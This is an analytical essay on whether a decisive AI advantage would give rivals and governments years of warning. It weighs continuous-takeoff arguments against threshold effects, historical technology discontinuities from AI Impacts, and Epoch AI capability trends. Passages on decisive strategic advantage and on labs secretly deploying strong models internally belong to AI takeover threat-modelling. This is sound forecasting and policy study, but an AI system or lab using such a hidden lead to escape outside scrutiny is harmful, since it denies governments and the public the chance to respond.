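# Would Decisive AI Give Years of Warning? The Case from Continuous Progress and Its Critics

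## What a warning gap is and why some think it is overstated

Several companies, most of them American or Chinese, are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do most intellectual work at least as well as people can. Some also aim to build superintelligence, which would outperform people at nearly all such work. People who study war and the balance of power have begun to ask what would happen if one state or company built such AI well before the rest. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose book *Superintelligence* shaped much of this discussion, called the extreme outcome a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for its holder to impose its will on all rivals.

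If such a lead is possible, would everyone else see it coming in time to respond? Some strategists fear that they would not, and that AI could arrive like a secret weapon. Others expect AI to spread over years and in plain view, as electricity did.

### Superweapon or electricity

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) take the first view. They group AI with nuclear, chemical and biological technology, and they think it could yield a "superweapon" that catches rivals by surprise. A state with "subnuclear dominance" could subdue its adversaries even while their nuclear deterrents still worked, for instance with a cyberweapon that wrecked a country's critical infrastructure all at once. A state with a "strategic monopoly" would have overturned the nuclear balance as well, which is roughly Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage. They find the comparison with electricity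 useful as a starting point, but think it leaves out the danger to national security. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, claims more bluntly in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of *Situational Awareness*, that whoever leads on superintelligence will have a decisive military advantage.

Electricity is the standard example of a general-purpose technology, which changes an economy by spreading through many industries, each adopting it in its own time. If AI is like that, the warning problem hardly arises, because the spread is itself the evidence. Dumbacher (2025), in *The Path of Most Resistance*, notes that strategists compare new technologies to both electricity and nuclear weapons, and she expects AGI to follow the path of earlier "non-kinetic" innovations, those that do not work by physical force. *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence*, from Perry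 World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania, makes a military version of the point, arguing that the gains from having AGI first are smaller than people tend to assume because war is competitive and the other side adapts. Webster (2025), in *Sprinters, Marathoners & Skeptics on the Future of AI & Power*, describes a similar split among those who work on AI and national security. He divides them into "sprinters", who think profound disruption is imminent, "marathoners", who expect AI to spread selectively from sector to sector, and skeptics, who are reminded of the dot-com bubble.

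The electricity and superweapon comparisons could both be true of AI, because the first concerns how a technology spreads once many people have it and the second concerns what its first owner can do before it has spread. If so, years of visible adoption might reveal little about the capability that rivals most needed to know about.

### When a warning comes too late

Some definitions make the question sharper. Warning time is the time between evidence that outsiders can recognise and the arrival of a decisive strategic advantage. Response time is the time a government, rival or public needs to act effectively once it has recognised that evidence. A warning gap is the shortfall when warning time is shorter than response time. ("Warning gap" is not a settled term in the literature. It has only this meaning here.) A gap exists, then, when

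(date of decisive advantage − date of recognisable evidence) < response time.

Suppose a company publishes test results in month 0 that convince governments a decisive advantage may be coming. The advantage arrives in month 30, and an effective response takes 18 months. Governments have 30 months of warning, a year more than they need. If the company instead withholds the results and outsiders first learn of them in month 20, warning time falls to 10 months, leaving a gap of 8 months even if nothing else changes. Learning of the results any time after month 12 would leave a gap.

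AI progressed at the same speed in both versions, and only the time when other people found out differed. An argument about the pace of AI therefore cannot show by itself whether there is a warning gap. That also depends on who is responding. A rival company that can catch up in six months has no gap even in the second version, while a legislature that needs three years has one in both.

### Continuous, slow, forecastable, visible

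Arguments about warning often conflate four properties of AI progress, any of which can hold while another fails. Progress is *continuous* when it contains no large jumps. A jump above the previous trend is a discontinuity, and its size is the number of years the same progress would have taken at the earlier rate. Progress is *slow* when it takes a long time in calendar time. It is *forecastable* when someone could predict it from data available beforehand, and *visible* when people outside the AI company can observe it as it happens.

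The case that matters most here is progress that is continuous but fast. *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* compares it to Mount Everest, whose face is continuous, with each point barely higher than the one a millimetre away, but which nobody sensible would want to ski down. The essay discusses a model of takeoff, the period in which AI goes from modest influence on the world to overwhelming influence. Tom Davidson, who built the model, measures takeoff as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could automate all of them. In *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he gives about a 10% chance that this takes under three months, 25% that it takes under one year, 50% under three years and 80% under ten, all on the condition that AGI arrives by 2100. He therefore puts somewhere between a quarter and a half of his probability on takeoffs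 shorter than the 18-month response in the example above. This comparison gives only a rough sense of scale, because Davidson called his numbers in flux and not robust, and full automation is not the same event as a decisive advantage.

The word "slow" can mislead. According to AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, Bostrom used "slow takeoff" for one lasting decades or centuries, "moderate" for months or years, and "fast" for minutes to days. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, calls a takeoff slow if world output doubles over some four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Bostrom would have called most such takeoffs "moderate". Christiano's sense is the usual one in this debate, so "slow" does not imply several decades of adjustment.

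Progress can also be steady without anyone noticing where it leads. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a hypothetical AI whose effective IQ triples every year, though people can measure it only vaguely and indirectly. In the year it goes from 5 to 15, somebody publishes a paper in a third-tier journal. In the year it goes from 66 to 200, all of society changes. At that rate, the AI takes about 28 months to go from 15 to 200, so a government that understood the paper would have had time for a response that takes 18 months. A government that noticed only when the AI reached 66 would have had 12 months, leaving a warning gap of 6 months. The paper looks like evidence in hindsight, but it is much harder to say whether anyone could have recognised it as evidence at the time.

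The other combinations also occur. When DeepMind announced the results of AlphaFold 2, its program for predicting protein shapes, the advance was visible to everyone but still shocked specialists. The physicists who built the first nuclear reactor at the University of Chicago in 1942 could predict roughly when its chain reaction would sustain itself, while wartime secrecy kept outsiders from knowing that the reactor existed.

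### The continuity case

The continuity case is the argument that strategists overstate the danger of a warning gap. It has three premises.

1. AI capability, and the economic trends around it, are smooth enough for outsiders to forecast.
2. If takeoff is slow, the world will see AI's effects accelerate years before anyone gains a decisive advantage.
3. AI labs cannot keep large advances secret.

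If these hold, recognisable evidence arrives early, and most of those who need to respond will have the time.

Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) give some support to the first premise in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND. They judge that several inputs to AI forecasts have real predictive value: the growth of computing power follows from hardware economics, investment reflects bets by people with money at stake, and model performance has risen fairly regularly with the resources used. They also want monitoring systems that can detect discontinuities as well as extend trends, which suggests that they would not rely on smooth progress alone.

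The reasoning behind the second premise comes mostly from *Takeoff speeds* (Christiano, 2018). A slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build the worse version first. A slightly worse version of an incredibly powerful AI would already transform the world, producing growth almost as fast and military capabilities almost as great. Investors also have a reason to fund the weaker system first. If a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then half that money, spent six months earlier, would probably have bought an AI that could "merely" transform it, and six months of enormous profits would have repaid the investor. Investors do not usually pass up profits that large, so the decisive system should arrive in a world that weaker systems have already transformed.

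The third premise is about companies and the people who work in them, and someone could reject it while accepting the other two. Sarma and colleagues give one reason to doubt it. They think the most relevant indicator of rapid gains is how much AI is speeding up AI research, and that labs could measure this far more reliably than outsiders could infer it from indirect signals.

The case is stronger because outsiders could get warning from either a forecast of the trend or a leak. But the premises could fail together. Suppose AI begins to speed up the research that produces better AI (the research feedback loop), and this happens quickly inside one company, with models that nobody else has used. Forecasts based on the old trend would then be misleading, the wider economy would have had no time to react, and a leak would have to come from a small group within a few months.

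The first of two replies to the continuity case is about threshold effects, in which a small change in some quantity causes a large change in what a system or its owner can do. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who has warned about AI since the 2000s, likes the example of a nuclear chain reaction. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a transcript in which he answers Christiano's essay passage by passage, he points to the multiplication factor, the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. The reaction dies away at 0.999 but keeps growing at 1.001. He agrees that a slightly worse reactor came before the first one that worked, but says it existed about an hour earlier.

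The other reply is about internal deployment, the use of an AI model inside the company that built it. The release gap is the time between a model's first use inside a lab and its availability to outsiders. During that time, the strongest AI in the world may be one that no outsider has tested. Yudkowsky also describes a version of this, in which a lab uses a model on its own research, gets excited by the results, gives it ten times the computing power, debates whether to alert a particular person outside the company, and decides against it. He offers the story as one possibility among many.

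The three premises concern when evidence appears or how long after it the advantage arrives, not how quickly governments respond. Even if all three are true, a slow enough government could still have a warning gap. Christiano supposes in his essay that by the time very powerful AI exists, "everyone is already freaking out". Yudkowsky replies that during Covid the alarm was real, but the authorities still moved at their usual pace. Sarma and colleagues acknowledge that events may overtake much of the institutional preparation they recommend if AGI comes within one to four years, as some leaders of AI labs expect.

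### Who holds which view

The economist Robin Hanson and Yudkowsky debated this in 2008, before current AI systems existed. Hanson expected gradual change, like the agricultural or industrial revolutions, with many inventions building on one another. Yudkowsky expected very rapid progress once researchers had built something like a human mind. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* treats Christiano as Hanson's successor on the gradual side, and credits Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, with many examples of technologies that improved smoothly.

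On the other side, Yudkowsky argues mainly from thresholds. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster formerly at OpenAI, has argued that the point of no return may well come before economic growth speeds up, which would remove the evidence the second premise relies on. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, has emphasised the concern about internal deployment.

The disagreement is a matter of degree. Even Christiano, the leading defender of the gradual view, put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three. A government that shared his view would still have good reason to prepare for a short warning.

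### Why more warning is not always safer

A long warning period may also be dangerous, though we have so far treated warning as a good thing. In her chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), the political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the "pre-AGI zone", a long period when states know that something is coming but cannot tell how far their rivals have got or what those rivals intend.

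Kreps's argument builds on the political scientist Robert Jervis's work on the security dilemma. When one state takes steps to protect itself, another cannot tell whether those steps are defensive, so it assumes the worst and builds up in turn. Soon each side may fear that waiting means facing a stronger enemy later. Her historical example is 1945 to 1962, when the United States and the Soviet Union understood each other poorly and went through crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A rival's progress in AI may be even harder to judge, because a state can count missiles, whereas AI progress lies in datasets, private code and private computing clusters.

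This exposes a weakness in the warning-time condition, which treats evidence as arriving on a single date. In Kreps's zone, evidence arrives in pieces, most of them ambiguous, and states act on what they fear. Their possible responses include attacks, and a longer warning leaves more time for those too. Hendrycks and colleagues note that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, and they expect states to consider sabotaging a rival's AI data centres.

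Kreps concludes that a faster and more open race might be safer than a slow and murky one. Her conclusion depends heavily on openness, because she assumes that governments and competing companies can follow benchmark results and the scale of training. If they can, much of the ambiguity is already gone. Otherwise, speed shortens the murky period but also reduces warning time. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, objects to the speed itself, because companies in a hurry cut corners on safety. *Short timelines and slow, continuous takeoff as the safest path to AGI* takes nearly the opposite position to Kreps on pace, arguing that a slow, continuous takeoff is safer than a fast, discontinuous one and that time during takeoff is worth more than time before it.

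## How often technologies have jumped ahead of trend

The simplest argument for the first premise of the continuity case is that most technologies improve steadily, so AI probably will too unless someone can show that it is unusual. In *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, AI Impacts judged the chance of any particular large jump in a technology to be "quite low" if we know nothing special about that technology. It found the arguments that AGI is different "uncompelling, but not decisively so".

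At that point the project had verified only about five jumps of more than ten years. Its researchers kept looking, and Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reported enough new cases to shift her view. She wrote that jumps were "more common than I thought previously", though still not that common.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts began by asking people for examples. In 2015 it offered $50 to $500 for a good one, as Hsu (2015) reported in *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise*. According to its *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, AI Impacts collected about ninety suggestions from the bounty, questions on Facebook and Quora, conversations, and a Google Images search for graphs that looked abrupt. For each case they investigated, the researchers looked for a metric with usable historical data, such as the pounds of cotton one worker could gin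 in a day. They have not finished investigating around fifty of the suggestions, often because they lacked data.

When the researchers convert a jump into years of earlier progress, they also subtract the years that actually passed:

jump = (new record − old record) ÷ earlier progress per year − years since the old record.

Suppose the record for some machine had been rising by 2 units a year and stood at 100 in 2000. In 2010 a new design reaches 350. The 250-unit gain would have taken 125 years at the old rate but took only 10, so the new design is 115 years ahead of trend. AI Impacts would call this jump "large" because it is more than 100 years, and it calls jumps of 10 to 100 years "moderate".

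This calculation assumes that the old trend was a straight line. If the record had instead been growing by 2% a year, going from 100 to 350 would have taken about 63 years, and the jump would shrink to about 53 years. The researchers chose between linear and exponential trends by judgement, leaning towards exponential when the data were ambiguous. Since many historical records are sparse or noisy, they also judged whether each jump fell clearly outside any plausible continuation of the old trend, and called those that did "robust".

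Under the formula, a record that stands still for a century and then catches up in a single leap scores zero, because it ends up where the old trend would have put it. The leap might still have seemed sudden to people at the time.

Suspension bridges jumped well ahead of trend in 1931. Korzekwa (2020), in *Description vs simulated prediction*, notes that the longest span grew from 176 metres in 1826 to 564 metres in 1929, or about 3.8 metres a year. The George Washington Bridge then beat the record by more than 500 metres, equal to over 130 years of progress at the earlier rate.

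The most famous case is nuclear weapons. The metric is the relative effectiveness factor, the weight of TNT needed to do the same job as one unit of weight of the explosive. It rose from around 0.5 to around 2 over about a thousand years, doubling roughly every 500 years. Fat Man, the bomb the United States dropped on Nagasaki in 1945, had a factor of about 4,500. Getting from 2 to 4,500 takes just over 11 doublings, or about 5,600 years at the old rate. Using more exact data than these rounded figures, AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates the jump at about 7,000 years of progress, up from the project's earlier estimate of 6,000. The jump is still more than 3,000 years if the old trend was linear or if early gunpowder is left out.

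AI Impacts thinks the jump to nuclear weapons came from the gap between chemical and nuclear energy, not from Yudkowsky's chain reaction, which may seem the more obvious cause. Grace (2015) observed in *What's up with nuclear weapons?* that matter typically stores about a hundred thousand times more nuclear energy than chemical energy by mass, with nothing across three orders of magnitude in between. Christiano's argument relies on somebody building a slightly worse version first, but nobody could have built an explosive halfway between TNT and a fission bomb.

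### The ten large jumps

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015, last substantially updated in 2020) attributes robust jumps of more than a century ahead of trend to ten events.

| Event | Date | Metric | Years ahead of trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser | c. 2650 BC | Height of tallest structure | over 1,000 |
| SS *Great Eastern* | 1850s | Ship size | about 400 |
| First transatlantic telegraph | 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
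| Second transatlantic telegraph | 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun | 1918 | Altitude reached | 227 |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight | 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge | 1931 | Longest bridge span | over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons | 1945 | Explosive power per unit of weight | about 7,000 |
| First intercontinental ballistic missile | 1957 | Speed of a military payload across the Atlantic | about 500 |
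| YBa₂Cu₃O₇, a ceramic | 1987 | Warmest superconductor | 140 |

The technologies that jumped ahead of trend are an odd collection. The *Great Eastern* weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship, apparently because its designer, Isambard Kingdom Brunel, thought such a large ship was a good idea. It ran at a loss for years. The Paris Gun, which Germany used to bombard Paris in the First World War, fired shells 25 miles into the air when the previous record was about one mile, but it could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. Grace suggests that such a gun may have been feasible for some time but not worth building.

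The transatlantic flight and the missile are more relevant to warning. Planes had been getting faster since 1903, but they didn't count towards the record for crossing the Atlantic until they could reach the other side. In 1919 their range passed the necessary 1,600 miles or so, and sixteen years of improvement in speed appeared in the record all at once. The new record was about four times the speed of the fastest liner. The record jumped again in 1957, because a ballistic missile has to travel at thousands of miles an hour to get that far at all. This second jump was a discontinuity in the crossing record, but as Grace points out, someone following rocket speeds could have predicted it.

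AI Impacts adds five robust jumps of between ten and a hundred years: the warship HMS *Warrior* (1860), the Eiffel Tower (1889), the Fairey Delta 2 aircraft (1956), some pellets shot into space (1957) and the Burj Khalifa skyscraper (2009). Several famous inventions are missing from both lists. Penicillin, for instance, did not reduce American syphilis deaths even ten years ahead of trend, because treatment was already improving very quickly when it arrived.

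### What the sample can support

AI Impacts' pages give different totals because they count different things. The study covers 38 trends in 21 areas, such as ship size. (Grace's post gives 37 trends at the start and 38 in its summary.) Twenty of the trends contained at least one jump of more than ten years, for a total of 88 jumps. These came from only 63 events, because a single event can break several records, as the 1919 flight did for both passengers and military payloads. Ten events produced the large robust jumps in the table, five produced the moderate robust ones, and the other 48 produced jumps in trends too unclear for the researchers to be confident. The ten large events account for 14 jumps in 12 of the 38 trends, which gives the study's headline rate of 32%.

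People had suggested these cases because they looked discontinuous, so the result does not show that a third of technologies make a large jump. AI Impacts calls the result a "loose upper bound" on how often similar trends jump. The bound is loose partly because the researchers followed some trends for only a short period and may have missed jumps at other times.

Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, tried to avoid the selection problem in *A prior for technological discontinuities* (2020). He took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list whose editors presumably had no interest in discontinuities, briefly researched each, and judged that 12 of them (24%) had undergone a big discontinuity. He guessed that a third of the 12 would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which leaves 4 out of 50, or roughly 10% after rounding.

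That guess looks reasonable. In a comment under the essay, someone from AI Impacts wrote that the project had investigated eight of the same technologies, nearly all of which Sempere had thought plausibly big, and found jumps in three, all large and robust. Eight is a very small sample, and Sempere admits that his interests may lead him to see discontinuities too readily. Still, 10% is probably a better starting point than 32% for the chance that a technology ever makes a large, robust jump.

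### The choice of metric

A critic can object that these percentages depend on what one measures and which curve one fits. The Eiffel Tower was about 10,000 years ahead of the trend for the tallest structure ever built, but 54 years ahead of the trend for the tallest freestanding structure then in existence. The *Great Eastern* was 400 years ahead of trend, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if one fits a hyperbola, a curve that rises to infinity at a finite date, to the sizes of earlier warships. The first transatlantic telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words. It was a huge advance for short messages, but a ship would have been quicker for anything over about 1,400 words.

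Nuclear weapons show no sign of a jump in explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts estimates that in 2014 dollars an extra bomb of the Fat Man type cost about $16,800 per ton of TNT equivalent. TNT itself cost about $10,400 a ton in 1920. Spreading the cost of the whole Manhattan Project over the nine bombs the United States had built by the end of its 1946 tests raises the nuclear figure to about $111,000 per ton. The comparison is rough, since the TNT price leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb.

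The researchers could reply that they left out contrived metrics, such as the rate at which a certain grocery store delivered seltzer to Grace's street. When the concern is warning, it is also natural to choose metrics by asking what a rival would care about. In 1945 that was whether one aircraft could destroy a city, which depends on explosive power per unit of weight and hardly at all on cost per ton. But the right metric is much easier to identify after the event. Nobody can be sure which measure of AI will matter in the same way, so a low average rate of jumps across many metrics is less reassuring than it sounds.

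Another commenter on Sempere's essay made a harsher version of the complaint. With enough archives and hindsight, the commenter argued, people can make almost any development look continuous, and it helps nobody that a few specialists watched a number rise without knowing what it meant. The commenter asked whether progress in large ships was continuous for the Aztecs. That is a fair question for anyone who argues that smooth curves mean long warning, because a curve gives warning only if the people at risk could have seen and understood it.

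### Where people were already trying

Defenders of continuity have a more specific reason to expect smooth progress in AI. When many people are working to improve something, they have usually found the easy gains already, so jumps should be rarer.

AI Impacts' data partly fit this. The researchers separated a product's "features", which are good to have but not its main purpose, from measures close to that purpose. The 16 trends in features, such as the size of ships, contained 73 jumps of more than ten years, 32 of them large. The six trends in main performance contained two such jumps, neither of them large. However, six trends are not many, and the researchers may have picked features because they looked jumpy or were easy to measure. Grace lists the effect of optimisation pressure among the study's open questions.

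Some of the large jumps also count against the argument. Shipping companies had been competing over the speed of Atlantic crossings for about eighty years, with a special title for the fastest liner, when the aeroplane overtook them. Armies had wanted stronger explosives for centuries. In both cases the effort went into improving the existing approach, and the jump came from a different one. Optimisation pressure seems to protect a trend against surprises from the approach people already use, but much less against surprises from a rival approach, unless people are watching the rival too.

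For AI, this supports continuity on the well-known benchmarks that developers compete to top, but it provides little evidence about effects that nobody was tracking. A model trained to write better software might also become much better at breaking into other people's software. If nobody had been measuring that ability, there would be no earlier trend to compare it with and no particular reason to expect a smooth one.

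### The nuclear exception

Of the 38 trends, nuclear weapons most resemble what strategists fear, so a government worried about a decisive advantage has good reason to give them more weight than the others. A base rate weights all the trends equally, including bridge spans, and by the usual logic of base rates one should not build a forecast around the most extreme case, which here is nuclear weapons.

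One reply is that a large jump does not make a weapon decisive. Three of the ten events in the table were weapons, and one of them, the Paris Gun, did not win the war for Germany.

A stronger reply draws on *Observed patterns around major technological advancements*, where Korzekwa (2022) argues that the first version of almost anything is terrible. The first transatlantic telegraph cable failed within weeks, and it took eight years to get a second one working. The first non-stop transatlantic flight ended in a crash landing in Ireland, and the first apparatus for purifying penicillin did not make enough to save its first patient. If decisive AI is like this, others will have some time to react between the first demonstration and a useful version.

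Korzekwa's clearest exception, though, is the nuclear bomb. The Manhattan Project needed a usable weapon quickly, in secret and from extremely scarce materials, so its scientists solved many practical problems before they tested anything. He concludes that the first version of an important AI capability could be strategically valuable immediately under similar conditions, such as a multi-billion-dollar effort by a state. He also thinks there is about a 50% chance that at least one of his patterns is mostly wrong. Even so, asking whether an AI project looks more like the telegraph company or the Manhattan Project is probably a better guide than averaging over both.

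### How far the base rate should move an estimate

On average, each trend in AI Impacts' study had one large robust jump per thousand years, or about a 1% chance of one per decade. Sempere starts with about the same rate. He gives a technology a 10% chance of ever having such a jump and, if it does, a 1% chance each year. For AI he raises these to 30% and 2%, which gives a chance of between 5% and 6% per decade, though he says he did not make this adjustment "in a principled way".

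These odds are for a single metric, but a decisive advantage could come from any of several capabilities. If twenty capabilities mattered and each had an independent 1% chance of a large jump in a decade, the chance of at least one such jump would be about 18%. In practice, a better model tends to improve at many things together, so the jumps would not be independent. If each capability still had a 1% chance, the chance of at least one jump would be somewhere between 1% and 18%.

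The threshold for counting a jump matters more than any of this. AI Impacts did not count jumps of less than ten years, and it reasonably describes computer chess as very smooth, although one point in 2008 was four years ahead of trend. In the previous section's example, a government had 30 months of warning and needed 18, so an advance that came 13 months early would have left it short of time. A commenter on Sempere's essay calculated that a secret trillion-dollar AI project, at a time when the largest projects cost about $100 million, would put its owner slightly less than four years ahead of the trend in computing power. Any rival would have noticed that lead, but, as the commenter said, AI Impacts would probably not have recorded it even as a small discontinuity.

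Progress can also speed up without a jump. Around the arrival of jet-propelled cars, the annual rise in the land speed record went from 1.8 miles per hour to 164, yet AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years when it treated the whole record as one linear trend. But 15 of the 38 trends had a sharp change of pace, and in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace calls this a quick observation that someone should check. If it holds, a jump in AI would be a sign of faster progress to come, and forecasts based on the old rate would still be wrong afterward.

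How much the base rate should change someone's forecast depends on the size of the jump they fear. Someone who gave even odds to a jump equal to a century of earlier progress in a widely tracked measure of AI should probably drop below 10%, unless they have a specific reason to think AI is unusual. The base rate should hardly affect the worry that AI will run a year or two ahead of forecasts, because the study was not designed to count surprises that small.

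## How smooth and predictable AI progress has been

Measurements of AI itself can detect surprises of a year or two, which the historical study could not. The most useful is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which the research organisation Epoch AI combines each model's results on many benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems, into a single score. Since September 2024 the best score has risen in almost a straight line, by about 14 points a year.

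Recent AI progress has been smooth, which supports part of the first premise. But the premise is also that outsiders can forecast this progress, and the current trend line is roughly twice as steep as the previous one. Epoch AI dated this speed-up to April 2024 using data that ran to December 2025, twenty months later.

### How the index turns test scores into a line

A single benchmark is useful only for a while. At first almost every model fails it, later almost every model passes, and at either extreme the scores barely distinguish one model from another. To compare models across several years, Epoch AI fits an S-shaped curve to each benchmark. The standard formula for such a curve is

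expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(C − D))),

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how steeply scores rise as capability passes that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. Nobody sets the difficulties by hand. The analysts estimate them from the results, which is possible because many models have taken overlapping sets of tests. A model needs results on at least four benchmarks to get a score.

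The index's scale is arbitrary. It is set so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150, and it has no maximum. In theory a 10-point gain is equally impressive anywhere on the scale, but steady gains on the index can correspond to very rapid growth in another measure. When the index launched, 5 points corresponded roughly to a doubling in the length of the tasks AI could complete, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. If that still held, a gain of 14 points a year would mean that AI could complete tasks about seven times longer each year.

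The table below lists some record-setting models. Its last column shows where the frontier would have been if it had kept rising from April 2024 at the earlier rate of 8.3 points a year. The scores date from 1 September 2026, except the last, which comes from Epoch AI's *AI software progress* two weeks later.

| Model | Released | Index score | Earlier trend continued |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | |
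| Claude 3 Opus | February 2024 | 126.5 | |
| GPT-4 Turbo | April 2024 | 127.6 | 127.6 |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | 131.2 |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | 133.4 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 147.1 | 136.1 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | 138.7 |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | December 2025 | 155.1 | 141.6 |
| GPT-5.5 Pro | April 2026 | 161.7 | 144.6 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 166 | 147.6 |

### Why single tests jump while the index does not

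Scores on individual benchmarks have risen much more abruptly. On MATH, a set of competition math problems, the best model scored about 7% in 2021. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, reported in *AI Forecasting: One Year In* (2022) that the record had reached 50.3% by June 2022.

Steady progress can produce jumps of this kind because of the S-shaped curve. Suppose a benchmark has a steepness of 0.4, the best model scores 5% today, and capability rises by 14 points a year. Six months ago the best score was 0.3%. Six months from now it will be about 46%, and in a year about 93%. Capability grew by the same 7 points in each half-year, but someone who watched only this benchmark would have seen little progress followed by a sudden jump. On a benchmark with a steepness of 0.1, the climb from 5% to 95% would take more than four years at the same rate of progress.

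The index undoes this distortion by converting scores back into capability. It also combines benchmarks of different difficulty, so scores on some are usually rising steeply while scores on others are flat. The analysts add new benchmarks as models approach the maximum scores on old ones. They added seven in the summer of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

The straight line since 2024 appears to be a real finding rather than an artifact of how the index is made, because the table shows a long pause and then a rapid rise in 2023 and 2024. GPT-4 led for about a year, and Epoch AI found that no model since has led for even a third as long. Claude 3 Opus passed GPT-4 by 0.3 points in February 2024, and the frontier then rose by 16 points in less than ten months.

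A more serious problem is that the overall average hides differences between abilities. GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall in September 2026 but 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 led with 167. At 14 points a year, the 6-point gap between Astra's two specialist scores equals about five months of progress. A highly specialised model can also get a low overall score while being very capable in its own field. If a decisive advantage came from one narrow ability, the index might be one of the least useful measures for detecting it.

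High scores can also leave practical ability in doubt. By November 2026 GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were at the top of the index, but Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that when its staff tried the models on their own work, neither met the standard they would expect of an employee. An outsider could not have learned this from the index scores alone.

### A bend or a step

The continuity case is compatible with progress speeding up, as long as there are no large jumps. Faster progress from 2024 onward would therefore fit the case, unless frontier capabilities also made a large jump.

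To find the change, the analysts fitted two straight lines joined at a bend, tried 5,000 dates for the bend and kept the one that fitted best. The best date was 8 April 2024, with a rise of 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after. When they repeated this on resampled data, the 90% range for the date ran from March 2023 to August 2024, and the later rate ranged from 1.3 to 3.1 times the earlier one. The evidence for a bend was good but not overwhelming. The analysts had only 17 record-setting models, and under the stricter of two standard penalties for added complexity, a single straight line still scored better in about a fifth of the resamples.

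Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) revisited the question in April with more data and eight possible curve shapes. Epoch fitted each curve to the early part of a series, used it to predict the results of later models, then added one more observation and repeated this. It judged the curves mainly by how well they predicted six months ahead. Progress had sped up on three of four measures: the index, METR's task lengths and a composite of mathematics tests.

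The best predictions on those three measures came from two separate lines, one for "reasoning models", which work through a problem at length before answering, and one for other models. OpenAI released the first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The reasoning line starts higher and climbs two to three times as fast.

This looks like a step as well as a bend. In mid-September 2024, the reasoning line was at 137.3 and the older line was at 132.7. The older line was rising by about 6 points a year, so the gap equaled about nine months of progress. The first analysis may have put the bend before any reasoning model was on sale because it used two lines that had to meet, which cannot represent a step.

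We can also measure the jumps with AI Impacts' formula from the previous section. At the earlier rate of 8.3 points a year, o1-mini was about seven months ahead of trend when it appeared, and o1 added another five or six months in December. Both jumps are far too small for AI Impacts to have recorded. But in the six months after June 2024, the frontier moved about a year ahead of its old trend, which equals the government's whole margin in the first section's example.

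It is unclear how general the speed-up was. The fourth measure, a coding benchmark called WeirdML V2, showed none. It gives models five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, conditions that labs have not focused on in training. It also had only about a year of earlier data, so a change could have been hard to detect. The three measures that did show a speed-up rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically, so labs can train models by trial and error on a large scale. Progress may have been slower in fields where answers are harder to check, such as diplomacy or military planning.

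### Smooth afterwards, forecast beforehand

A series is smooth if a simple curve fits it in hindsight. It was forecast only if someone chose the curve beforehand and the new points landed close to it. The case for continuity depends on forecasts, but most of the evidence people offer for it is about smoothness.

In April 2024, GPT-4 Turbo scored 127.6. A forecaster who expected the frontier to keep rising by 8.3 points a year would have predicted 147.6 for early September 2026. GPT-5 passed that level in August 2025, thirteen months early. By September 2026 the frontier was at 166, which it would not have reached until November 2028 at the old rate.

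Even this forecaster has an unfair advantage, because the index takes GPT-5's score as one of its fixed points, so nobody could have had these exact numbers before August 2025. The 8.3 is also an average over more than two years, including the long pause after GPT-4. Someone who had looked only at the twelve months before Claude 3 Opus would have predicted almost no progress.

An alert observer could probably have noticed the change somewhat sooner. Projecting the line for older models to December 2024 puts the next record between 129 and 139, with 90% confidence, but o1 scored 142.7. That was a clear sign of change, though it could have been a one-time jump, with progress then returning to its old pace. Two months later, GPT-4.5, which is not a reasoning model, scored 137.6, only 2 points above the older line. For a while there were two lines, and an observer had to guess which one later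 models would follow.

Epoch AI (2026) wrote in January that leading benchmarks showed capabilities accelerating. Establishing this took about twenty months if the acceleration began in April 2024, the date given in the first analysis, or about fifteen if it began with the first reasoning models. Both delays are close to the 18 months that our example government needed for its whole response.

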